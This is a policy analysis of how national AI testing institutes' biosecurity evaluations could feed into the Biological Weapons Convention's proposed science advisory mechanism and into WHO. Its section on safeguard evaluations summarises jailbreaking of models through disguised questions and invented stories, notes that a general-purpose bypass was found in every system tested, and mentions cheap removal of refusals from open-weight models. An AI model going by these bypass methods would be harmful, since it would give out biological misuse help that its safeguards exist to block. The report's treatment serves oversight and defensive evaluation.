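# Connecting national AI biosecurity testing to the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization

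## What national AI institutes test, and what the Biological Weapons Convention and WHO do

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 international treaty that bans such weapons. It entered into force in 1975, almost half a century before the first institutes opened. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises states on biological risk.

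In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked human experts and AI models open-ended questions it had written about things that go wrong in laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, every frontier model that AISI was then testing beat the experts, and the most advanced models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which puts them above 80%.

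British ministers can read that result and act on it, but where it goes after that is much less clear. The BWC has no standing scientific body to receive and assess the finding, and its states parties (the states that have joined the treaty) are still negotiating one. WHO publishes guidance on risky research, but its role is to advise health authorities. If governments want a link, meaning a regular and agreed channel for sending an institute's findings to an international body and that body's questions to the institute, they will have to build it.

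### Who has an institute, and how it gets access to models

The institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was formed in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China, India and Russia are not on the list. Testing also happens outside the network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, runs a technical group with participants from evaluating organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*. The BWC has 190 states parties, so most delegations in Geneva probably come from governments that have no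 testing body of their own to ask what a result means.

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer. Developers give it access voluntarily, and they have some reason to, since it looks for weaknesses in their safeguards and helps fix them.

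The United States also tests models by agreement with developers. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, let officials from other agencies take part, and support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, since testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every question. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations.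 OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major US developers take part, but participation is voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI's position has become less secure since then. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put a new executive order into effect, though testing for the government's own use continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White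 House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described an office with no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and no public research output. AP puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer had put it at almost six times.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for judging the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under this voluntary scheme, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with models that cross a classified threshold before selected partners receive them. The order does not provide for biological testing, so such testing in the United States still seems to rest on the agreements with developers.

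Only the EU can compel a developer to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models (models trained on broad data for many tasks) since August 2026, exercised through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, order it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but only when documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office therefore has no standing right to test every model before release, and the British and American institutes get pre-release access only with developers' consent.

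Most of what the institutes have published on biology concerns general-purpose models, and AISI says it primarily evaluates large language models. Biological models are a separate class of software, trained on biological data for tasks such as protein design, and they often have different developers and users. If the institutes shared only their current output through a link to the Convention and WHO, it would include less about biological models than about general-purpose ones.

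### Three kinds of test

NTI distinguishes three kinds of study that press reports tend to confuse. Their designs can be similar, but each examines something different, and a diplomat who mistook one for another would draw the wrong conclusion.

A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs specified tasks. For example, testers might show a model a photograph of a petri dish from a school experiment, ask whether it is contaminated with mould, and compare the model's answers with those of trained microbiologists. AISI's tests use the same method with harder material. Its biology and chemistry question sets each contain over 280 open-ended questions, and people with doctorates or equivalent experience provide the baseline. AISI runs each model ten times on most tasks. Other tasks ask for laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI marks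 these out of ten for feasibility, and a protocol that scores under five lacks at least one essential component. It then had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were valid. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

The models that outscored experts on troubleshooting still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA routinely used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, for instance because they joined the parts in the wrong order. NTI points out that a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers got the best performance out of the system. AISI acknowledges that its own figures may generally understate what the models can do at their best.

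A safeguard evaluation tests whether the controls on an AI system prevent it from giving harmful help. Testers try to get answers that the developer has forbidden, for example by disguising their questions or inventing stories. In AISI's evaluations, these answers concern biological misuse. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across a wide range of forbidden requests. On the later one, this took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is a large improvement, but testers still bypassed the safeguards on both systems, and AISI has found a general-purpose bypass in every system it has tested.

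A good safeguard result shows only that particular controls worked in a particular configuration. The model may still contain dangerous biological knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and turn off the outer layers of monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded. For these models, a capability evaluation is more informative than a safeguard test.

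An uplift study compares how people perform with and without access to an AI system. In one that AISI ran on paper, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is different from being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), the success rate with the models would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

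AISI has said less about whether people can carry out a protocol than about whether they can write a feasible one. In its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is a correlation, and keener or more careful participants might well have both used the model more and done better anyway. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes AI systems helping non-experts to succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". A foreign ministry that relied on this press release would come away with a stronger claim than the institute's own text makes.

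None of the three measures biological risk directly, as NTI states explicitly. To infer a change in risk from a test score, according to NTI, an analyst has to specify the attacker, the setting and the path to harm, then show that the tested capability removes or weakens an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. A model's higher score on a knowledge test may make very little difference to a person with no materials, practical skill or laboratory. Evidence that a model can help someone recover from a failed experiment may matter more, because failed experiments are one of the points where people without training get stuck.

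### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC is short, and six of its articles bear on the subject.

- Article I commits states parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.
- Article IV requires each state party to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent those activities on its own territory.
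- Article V commits states parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems that arise under the convention.
- Article VI allows a state party that suspects a breach to complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges all of them to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.
- Article VII commits states parties to assist a member that asks for help, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger.
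- Article X commits states parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention software. Its central ban, in Article I, depends on purpose, so an AI model that gives excellent laboratory advice does not put any state in breach. Article VI's complaint procedure is for suspected violations and hardly fits an institute's test result. The closest fit is Article IV, which covers preventing misuse at home. A government that learns from its own institute that a model could help an amateur has learned something about how well it is preventing misuse, and it could reasonably report that to the other states. Article V would let one state raise a concern about a model with another, but its procedures start from a particular problem between states and were never meant to handle a steady flow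 of technical findings. Article X supports openness, and governments without an institute could cite it when they ask to see what others know.

The BWC has little institutional structure compared with other arms control treaties. States parties make their main decisions at Review Conferences, held roughly every five years. The next one, the tenth, is due in 2027. Between conferences they hold annual meetings, and since 2022 a Working Group has been negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty. They also submit yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on relevant facilities and activities.

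In practice all these bodies decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a text that everyone else supports. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that in 2025, for example, the Working Group moved from general debate to drafting, but procedural deadlock at the end of the year kept it from adopting a final substantive report. The annual Meeting of States Parties also ended without agreement on substance, according to the survey.

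The Implementation Support Unit, a handful of officials in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, handles the convention's day-to-day work. It organises meetings, collects the confidence-building reports and answers questions from states parties. It has neither the staff nor the mandate to assess a technical dossier on an AI model.

The BWC also has no inspectors. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have created an inspection system, but the effort collapsed in 2001. The treaty banning chemical weapons, by contrast, has its own organisation, with inspectors and a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 people who serve in a personal capacity. The BWC's equivalent of that board, the science advisory mechanism, is only a proposal in the Working Group's draft report. In August 2026 experts were still discussing its composition and procedures at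 a dialogue that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) and the support unit held alongside the Working Group.

Besides the convention, SIPRI mentions the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war; the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use; Security Council Resolution 1540; and export control groups. The Secretary-General's mechanism can send experts into the field only after someone alleges an attack, whereas an AI institute's findings would ideally come long before that.

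### The World Health Organization

WHO works mainly with health ministries and public health agencies. It advises them on disease surveillance, laboratory safety and the oversight of dual-use research, which is research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm. Its main text on dual-use research, the 2022 Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences, is voluntary. WHO has since turned the framework into a self-assessment tool, which UNIDIR describes as a step-by-step process that gives a state or an institution a risk score and a list of priority actions. Member states do have binding duties under the International Health Regulations, but those concern outbreaks and other public health events, which do not include an AI model's test score. WHO has no authority to judge whether a state is complying with the BWC, and much of its access to laboratories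 and outbreak data depends on governments trusting it to stay out of such judgements.

### Contacts that exist today

The people who test AI models and the people who look after the convention meet. UNIDIR and the support unit run online technical briefings for BWC states parties, and two dealt with AI. The first, in November 2025, covered biological design tools, the kind of software the institutes have published least about. Its speakers came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork. The programme in UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) includes nobody from a national AI institute.

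The second session, a 90-minute webinar on 5 February 2026, covered frontier AI in general. Unlike the first, it included an official from a testing body, Friederike Grosse-Holz of the AI Safety Unit in the EU AI Office, who was invited to speak alongside people from the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a discussion of regulatory practice and practical steps for the convention, intended partly to inform the Working Group's coordinators on science and technology. Of the known contacts, this is the closest to a link between a testing body and the convention, but it was a single webinar, and UNIDIR's account does not mention any sharing of evaluation results or any follow-up between the AI Office and the support unit.

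At the dialogues of August 2026, the session on practical tools covered both health and AI, including WHO's self-assessment tool and a RAND project that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk. UNIDIR names no national AI institute among the contributors to either dialogue. UNIDIR's interest in the subject has continued with *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), which counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover.

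Side events are the other regular meeting place. Non-governmental organisations hold them in the same building as the official sessions, usually over lunch or before the morning meeting, and attendance is optional for delegates. NTI used one at the 2025 Working Group to present a high-level statement on AI and the life sciences (NTI, *A Call to Action*, 2025). In December 2025 INHR (2025), an organisation that runs international expert dialogues, presented recommendations to governments on AI and biosecurity, with co-sponsors from India, China and the United States. Experts from Russia and Europe also contributed, giving the group a wider spread of countries than the institutes' network has. The experts had met at the BWC in Geneva during the year. INHR states that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views and that they took part as individuals, so none of them could commit an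 institute to anything.

A third route is through national delegations. Any state party can include staff from its institute in its delegation or submit a working paper based on their results, without anyone's permission. For the UK or the US, this would be the simplest way to present a finding to the other states parties. However, the finding would be a national statement, so the government would choose what to present and when, and other delegations would have no agreed way to question the people who ran the test.

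There is less evidence of a link to WHO. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop held alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where about 25 experts from government, industry and research proposed eight actions. One was that organisations such as WHO and UN institutes should provide focal points for work across sectors. RAND's summary does not name any office that took up the proposal.

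The formal agreements on record are between the institutes and developers, or among the institutes themselves. CAISI has agreements with companies, and Transformer reported that CAISI and AISI have a memorandum of understanding on research and model testing. The network's members have also agreed a first document on good evaluation practice. UNIDIR's accounts of the briefings and dialogues mention no agreement between an institute and either a BWC body or WHO. This is weak evidence that none exists, because governments would not use event notices to announce an agreement, and a confidential one would not appear in them. Whether such an agreement exists is unconfirmed, but the support unit, WHO or the institutes could settle the question.

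## The case for a link through the convention's proposed science advisory mechanism

One reason to go through the BWC is that its 190 member states have promised to prevent the danger an institute measures when it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Those states already meet in Geneva every year, but they get very little technical advice, and the institutes could supply some on AI.

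The treaty also gives them a reason to ask for it, because Article XII requires reviews of the convention to take account of new scientific and technological developments. States parties have so far relied on occasional expert panels and on working papers from the few delegations with the staff to write them. Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) report in *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, that only twelve states parties and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) submitted papers on science or science advice between the Eighth Review Conference in 2016 and the Ninth in 2022. The Working Group had received eight such papers, from five states, since August 2023.

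Forman and colleagues argue that a shared advisory body would give every state party timely findings, whatever its own scientific resources. They cite the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which found no national oversight of dual-use research of concern in 183 of 195 countries. A government without such oversight is unlikely to have anyone who can tell a capability evaluation from a safeguard evaluation. Without a shared body, it would depend on press reports or on what the British or American delegation chose to tell it.

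Supporters can add that most states already want such a body. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) surveyed states parties' views and studied the review bodies of other regimes. The following year, the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop such a mechanism for the BWC. CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports on BWC meetings, reported that by December 2024 delegations thought the science proposal was more mature than the parallel proposal on cooperation under Article X. Asking states to include AI evaluations in a body they are already designing is a smaller request than asking them for a new organisation.

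AI has also become part of the official argument for the mechanism. The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' collective ability to understand their governance, and told delegates that closing it "is precisely why our work here matters".

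### How the mechanism would work

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) set out the full design in October 2025, and delegations have been revising it since. On 27 August 2026, the support unit circulated Rev.7, which includes all the changes from the August session. Delegations can still go back on any paragraph until they adopt the whole report, which they are due to try to do in December.

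The mechanism would be purely advisory, with no authority to decide policy. It would have two standing bodies and the option of temporary ones.

- The Review Group is open to every state party. Each may nominate one expert in a relevant scientific or technical field. The group meets for four days a year and makes a first, general review of the topics that states have set.
- The Reporting Committee has up to 25 members. It takes the same topics further and writes findings and recommendations, in two meetings of three days each year. In August delegations agreed that it may also meet informally online as often as necessary.
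- A temporary working group has up to 15 members and studies one narrow question for a limited time. Its members can come from outside the two standing bodies.

The institutes already study whether general-purpose models help untrained people with laboratory work. For the mechanism to take up this question under the October 2025 text, the Review Conference would first have to adopt, by consensus, a broad theme that covered it. States parties or the mechanism itself could then propose the specific topic. The Review Group would discuss it and send its review to the Reporting Committee. If the committee's members felt unable to judge the uplift studies, they could recommend a temporary group of specialists. The mechanism's chair would put that proposal to all states parties under a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The temporary group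 would need funding before it could start. Its report would go to both standing bodies and to the next annual Meeting of States Parties.

How far states could add topics between Review Conferences matters for AI, because a Review Conference in 2027 can hardly list the capabilities that will need attention in 2030. The question remains sensitive because it touches on the powers of the annual meeting, a subject Meyer set aside in August as too divisive for the plenary. Under the wording before delegates on 18 August, the Review Group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others that states parties approve. Delegates agreed a paragraph on topics later that week.

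Delegations argued at length about who should receive the reports. Russia wanted them to go to the Review Conference, which meets every five years, and pointed out that Article XII assigns the review of science to that meeting. The British delegate replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Germany, Panama and Singapore also asked for annual reporting. Iran wanted the committee's work to reach states only through the Review Group. According to CBW Events, a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day, under which the Review Group reports to states parties every year and the Review Conference receives a compilation covering all five years.

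Annual reports make the mechanism much more useful for AI than five-yearly ones would. A drawback of the compromise is that the people best able to interpret an evaluation are more likely to sit on the 25-member committee, whose conclusions would reach governments through a much larger body in which every state may have a nominee. The October text has both bodies adopt their reports by consensus and include minority views. In the August draft, "by consensus" was still in brackets in several places. If minority views stay in, the reports could state where experts disagree about what a test score means, and foreign ministry readers would learn more from that than from a vague sentence that everyone could accept.

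### Independent experts and their interests

Governments would nominate the members of both standing bodies, but members would serve as individuals. Under the October text, Reporting Committee members should be eminent people from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations, with preference for those who know both the relevant science and the convention. The Review Conference would appoint them, and only citizens of states parties would qualify. Terms in both bodies would generally last three years and be renewable once.

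The rules on conflicts of interest are less settled. On 18 August, delegates discussed a paragraph that would have each member of the committee and of any temporary group submit a statement to the support unit about activities that could affect, or appear to affect, their impartiality. Russia's delegate saw no need for it, arguing that the nominating government should check such things and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, answered that these declarations are extremely common in science and usually mandatory. Meyer repeatedly asked what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the blame would fall on the expert or the country. France suggested collecting statements before appointment so that governments could check them. The UK suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership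 of anyone who made a false or incomplete statement, and India proposed making the statements voluntary. The delegates left the question open.

An evaluator from AISI or CAISI would have an interest to declare. Both institutes rely on developers' consent, and an American evaluator could well end up advising other states about American products. The US delegate sensibly pointed out that a declared interest need not disqualify anyone and that the people with the most useful experience often have one. Rules that required no declarations would probably do institute staff more harm than good, because other delegations would have to guess at their ties to developers.

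### The chemical weapons board as a model

Supporters can point to a working precedent in the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At UNIDIR's August dialogue, experts from several international advisory bodies discussed what the BWC could borrow from it. The board's members serve as individuals for rotating terms, and the board keeps an informal balance of regions and of men and women. These arrangements help it stay independent and legitimate. Speakers also described how advisory bodies handle disagreement, and thought that a final report that records dissent is often more useful than one that does not.

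The OPCW board closely resembles the proposed Reporting Committee, and both have 25 seats. But the OPCW board has no counterpart to the Review Group, where every state can have an expert. BWC delegations added the Review Group to make the process inclusive, but it puts an extra stage between the specialists and the governments that need their advice. The OPCW board is also supported by a permanent organisation, whereas the BWC mechanism would have three new full-time posts in the support unit, and its mandate would lapse unless the next Review Conference renewed it.

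Appointing experts in a personal capacity has not kept politics out of the chemical treaty either. In the August debate, India's delegate said that experience there had raised concerns about conflicts of interest and how states might politicise them. The BWC draft's wording on regions and gender is also in dispute. The United States wants no reference to either, while Panama told the closing meeting that deleting them would be unacceptable, according to the United Nations transcript. Uganda's delegate said representation matters to his country because it has frequent outbreaks and would be shocked to find itself absent from meetings about them. The same concern would apply to AI, because a committee that drew its AI expertise only from the few countries with an institute would have trouble persuading the rest.

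### Where institute staff and findings could enter

Under the October 2025 text, someone from a national AI institute could take part in five ways.

| Role | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the Review Group | The expert's own government | One seat per state, for all fields of science |
| Member of the Reporting Committee | States nominate and the Review Conference appoints | Up to 25 seats; preference for people who know the convention |
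| Member of a temporary working group | The group's chair proposes names, and any state can object | Up to 15 seats, for citizens of states parties |
| Guest of a temporary working group | The group's chair | The role lasts only as long as the group does |
| Observer | The mechanism's chair, in writing | Can submit written views |

A government can nominate an official from its own institute to the Review Group without anyone's permission, but it has only one nomination, and a health or defence ministry would probably want a microbiologist. The easiest way for institute staff to take part is probably an invitation from the chair of a temporary group. The draft allows the chair to invite specialists from academia, research institutions, industry and other relevant organisations, and it sets no nationality rule for guests. Staff from the EU AI Office could therefore be invited, even though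 the EU is not a state party and has no nomination of its own.

Findings can reach the mechanism in fewer ways than people can. States can submit working papers, which a separate part of the draft encourages them to use for sharing their national approaches and lessons learned, and observers can submit written views. But the mechanism has no duty to consider a report that an institute sends on its own initiative. Institutions also can't hold seats, so an institute would lose its connection with the committee if the one evaluator serving there changed jobs.

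A link would also need a route for the mechanism's questions to reach an institute, and the October text provides none. Nothing in it lets the committee ask an institute to run a test, explain a method or supply an unpublished result. The text does not mention artificial intelligence, but the mechanism's remit is wide enough to include it, covering any development that could pose a significant risk for purposes contrary to the convention. On confidential material, the text offers little more than closed meetings and a reference to "assurances of confidentiality, as appropriate". An institute's lawyers would presumably want much more than that before releasing anything sensitive.

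An expert's duty to keep an employer's secrets would also conflict somewhat with serving in a personal capacity. An AISI scientist on the committee could explain the institute's published results and warn colleagues against misreading them, but could not share unpublished results without permission and would sometimes have to stay silent about matters directly relevant to the discussion. The arrangement could still be useful, but other members would have to know what the scientist was not free to discuss.

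States could close several of these gaps without renegotiating the mechanism's whole design. If they named AI evaluations in a theme or topic, governments would have a reason to nominate people who run them. States could also use a temporary group's mandate to request evidence from the institutes' network by a set date, though no institute would be obliged to answer.

### What the UNIDIR panellists proposed

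UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* includes three experts' suggestions for making the draft focus more on AI. Cassidy Nelson mainly proposed that states, when they adopt the mechanism, make the convergence of AI and the life sciences its first broad theme. She argued that AI models change in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, so states should not create the body and then spend another year deciding what it should study.

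This fits the October text well, since the Review Conference already chooses the broad themes. It would also be the easiest way for states to support a link. But a theme needs consensus, and a state that wanted the mechanism to begin with vaccines or disease surveillance could refuse to agree to anything else. Nelson's wording may make agreement easier, because it covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

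Nelson also proposes changes to another part of the draft, which encourages states to promote voluntary codes of conduct among relevant professionals and welcomes the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code for scientists. She thinks the guidelines are excellent but written largely for laboratory workers, while much of the new risk comes from computer scientists and AI engineers with no biosecurity training. She would name professionals in AI and computational biology in the text, and have governments encourage their AI sectors to adopt similar codes for training and releasing large biological models.

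A code of this kind would reach developers whom no institute tests, including many who build biological models, but nobody would have to follow it. States have already disagreed over the existing reference to a voluntary code, the Tianjin guidelines. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence on them, Iran wanted states only to "take note" of them, and China said it could accept nothing stronger than "acknowledge". Nelson's addition would go in the neighbouring paragraph, so it might avoid that dispute. She also proposed a digital verification exercise and counting cloud computing as Article X assistance.

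Geoffrey Otim asked states to consider an "AI-Biodesign Safety Framework" aligned with the convention. It would harmonise five things across countries: filters that stop harmful outputs, levels of access based on a tool's risk, definitions of off-limits areas, guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and expectations for audits. He also wanted it to include capacity-building so that countries in the Global South could use protected versions of beneficial tools.

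Otim's framework goes further than the mechanism could on its own. The committee could compare national practices and recommend common terms, because its remit includes developments in the governance of science. Only states could adopt a framework, and someone would have to carry out the audits. The institutes have relevant experience from evaluating safeguards, but they would need to do more work on biological design tools to be much help here. Defining off-limits areas is also difficult, because a precise public list of dangerous capabilities might help an attacker.

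Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asked that the mechanism share its monitoring of emerging technologies, including AI-enabled design tools, with states in a timely and transparent way, so that those who request help can find weaknesses in their national systems early. This would give countries without an institute a practical benefit from the arrangement. The October text only partly provides for it, because the support unit "may" post findings online and distribute them but does not have to, and the bodies deliberate in private. A firm commitment to publish would meet much of Zakaria's request.

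### The trial in Trieste

Scientists have already tried out a version of the mechanism, with AI as the topic. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the exercise with the US National Academies. It had two stages, to match the two standing bodies. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the open-ended group and narrowed the questions. A smaller group of experts then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024.

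The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste and 20 observers to join online, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024). Participants came from all five UN regional groups. The vice-chairs were from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and the rapporteurs were from Iran and Argentina. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, later the first author of the International Science Council's paper, was the scientific adviser. None of the officers or speakers named in the report worked for a national AI institute, which is unsurprising because AISI was only a few months old.

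The meeting opened with three briefings, on AI and the convention, practical uses of AI in South Africa, and the abilities and limits of language models and biological design tools. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups, which both discussed how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. The scientific adviser drafted the report overnight, and the participants revised it in several rounds. In their account of the process, the organisers acknowledged that a real body would need longer for this and stressed how much depends on independence and open deliberation (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

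Participants singled out AI-enabled protein design and synthesis as immediately relevant to the convention, because a tool for designing protein drugs might also help someone design a toxin. They thought a temporary working group that included virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists could usefully study it. They also proposed a primer for diplomats on what AI tools can and cannot do, and suggested that AI could be a standing item on the mechanism's agenda. They noted that AI produces digital outputs, and that someone still needs equipment and skill to turn these into physical material. They also noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. Some worried that attention to AI might distract from older biological threats that are easier for an attacker to carry out.

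The report deliberately made no recommendations. The exercise's organisers judged that it had successfully simulated both the convening of such a body and its deliberations. They were assessing their own work, but the record supports a modest version of their claim. Experts from very different countries, including Iran and the United States, agreed on a text about AI in two days. However, they took part by invitation, a rule kept their remarks anonymous, and governments did not have to approve the result. A real committee would have each of these advantages only in part, if at all.

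The exercise also gives an idea of how quickly such a report goes out of date. The Trieste report said that protein design tools did not scale to more complex systems such as viruses. Two and a half years later, or half the length of a five-year review cycle, Meyer told the Working Group about viruses designed with AI. The two statements may concern different kinds of software, so the first was not necessarily wrong. Still, a diplomat who relied on the report in August 2026 would have been badly out of date about what AI could do with a virus.

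### Would it only summarise what others publish?

A sceptic could accept the whole design and still doubt that it would add much. The two standing bodies would share ten days of funded meetings a year. They would have no laboratory, no agreement with any developer and no means of running a model with its safeguards removed, so they could not repeat an institute's test or check whether the testers had got the best performance out of a system. On this view, the committee would deliver, months later, a summary of reports that any government can already download.

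Forman and colleagues argue that an independent panel with members from every region has a credibility that a national institute lacks, and that delegations listen more to a panel the more credible it is. They want its members to be able to explain science to diplomats and to raise issues that states have not asked about. UNIDIR draws a similar lesson from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, whose advice had an effect only after someone had put it into terms that diplomats could use.

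A committee could do useful work without a laboratory. For instance, it could have warned foreign ministries that the British press release on novices went further than AISI's own text. It could also help states ask better questions. In *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie criticises the idea that policymakers simply pose a question and act on the answer. He points out that the way they phrase the question shapes the advice, and that the experts may know things about the context that the policymakers do not. If states asked whether AI can make a biological weapon, no existing test would settle the question. An evaluator on the committee could suggest asking instead which step a model makes easier, and for whom.

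The reply is weaker where the evidence is not public. If institutes publish less, as CAISI has been told to do, a committee that depends on published work will know a lot about the models Britain chooses to report on and little about the rest. It could not tell whether a government had held back an awkward result. Members' expertise would help them notice that something was missing, but would not give them the missing data.

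Credibility with delegations does not guarantee influence on their governments either. Forman and colleagues concede that multilateral advisory bodies are often little known in national capitals, where governments carry out the convention, and that their effect depends on delegations taking the advice home. In February 2026, Guthrie saw that delegations had different ideas about how anyone would use the mechanism's reports.

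The Trieste exercise lends the sceptic some support. Its participants worked from briefings and their own knowledge, and the report does not mention them seeing any evaluation results. They produced a sensible but general list of ways in which AI might help or harm. Nobody has yet tested whether the same sort of panel would reach sharper conclusions if it could discuss an uplift study with its authors. The academies could find out before the mechanism exists by repeating the trial with two or three published evaluations and inviting the people who ran them.

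## The case for a link through the World Health Organization

The BWC's science advisory mechanism is still a draft text. WHO has had an expert group on dual-use research since January 2024 and has published guidance, a self-assessment tool and a training course on the subject. It also deals routinely with health ministries in nearly every country. A national AI institute could start working with WHO now, without waiting for the 2027 Review Conference or for 190 states to agree.

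Supporters have a better argument than speed, which is that WHO can treat a worrying finding about biology as a health and safety problem. When someone raises the same finding at the BWC, other delegations will ask whether some state is breaking the treaty. WHO defines a biorisk as the chance of harm from accidents, inadvertent acts or deliberate misuse, so it can recommend precautions without deciding what anyone intended.

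A case from September 2026 shows why this could matter. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, described a disclosure by the AI developer Anthropic that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments with avian influenza. The experiments involved mutations that would help the virus adapt to mammals and spread more easily. The researchers had disguised their access, and the work had taken place at state institutions or laboratories with military ties. Some security experts were seriously alarmed, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology, using mutations already found in nature.

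A delegation that raised such a case at the BWC would come close to accusing a government. WHO could instead ask whether the laboratories had a review process for dual-use research and had used it. No laboratory would have to answer, but the question is easier to ask and settle. An institute could help by explaining how much a model's advice adds to what a trained virologist already knows.

### The 2022 framework

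WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) groups its advice under biorisk management, which has three parts. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Laboratory biosecurity means protecting materials, equipment and information from theft, loss and misuse. The third part is the oversight of dual-use research.

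The advice is based on nine ethical values and principles, and the terms that WHO defines for the framework include social justice and intergenerational justice. The framework does not give governments a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. WHO states that the framework is "not intended to be prescriptive" and sets no specific standards.

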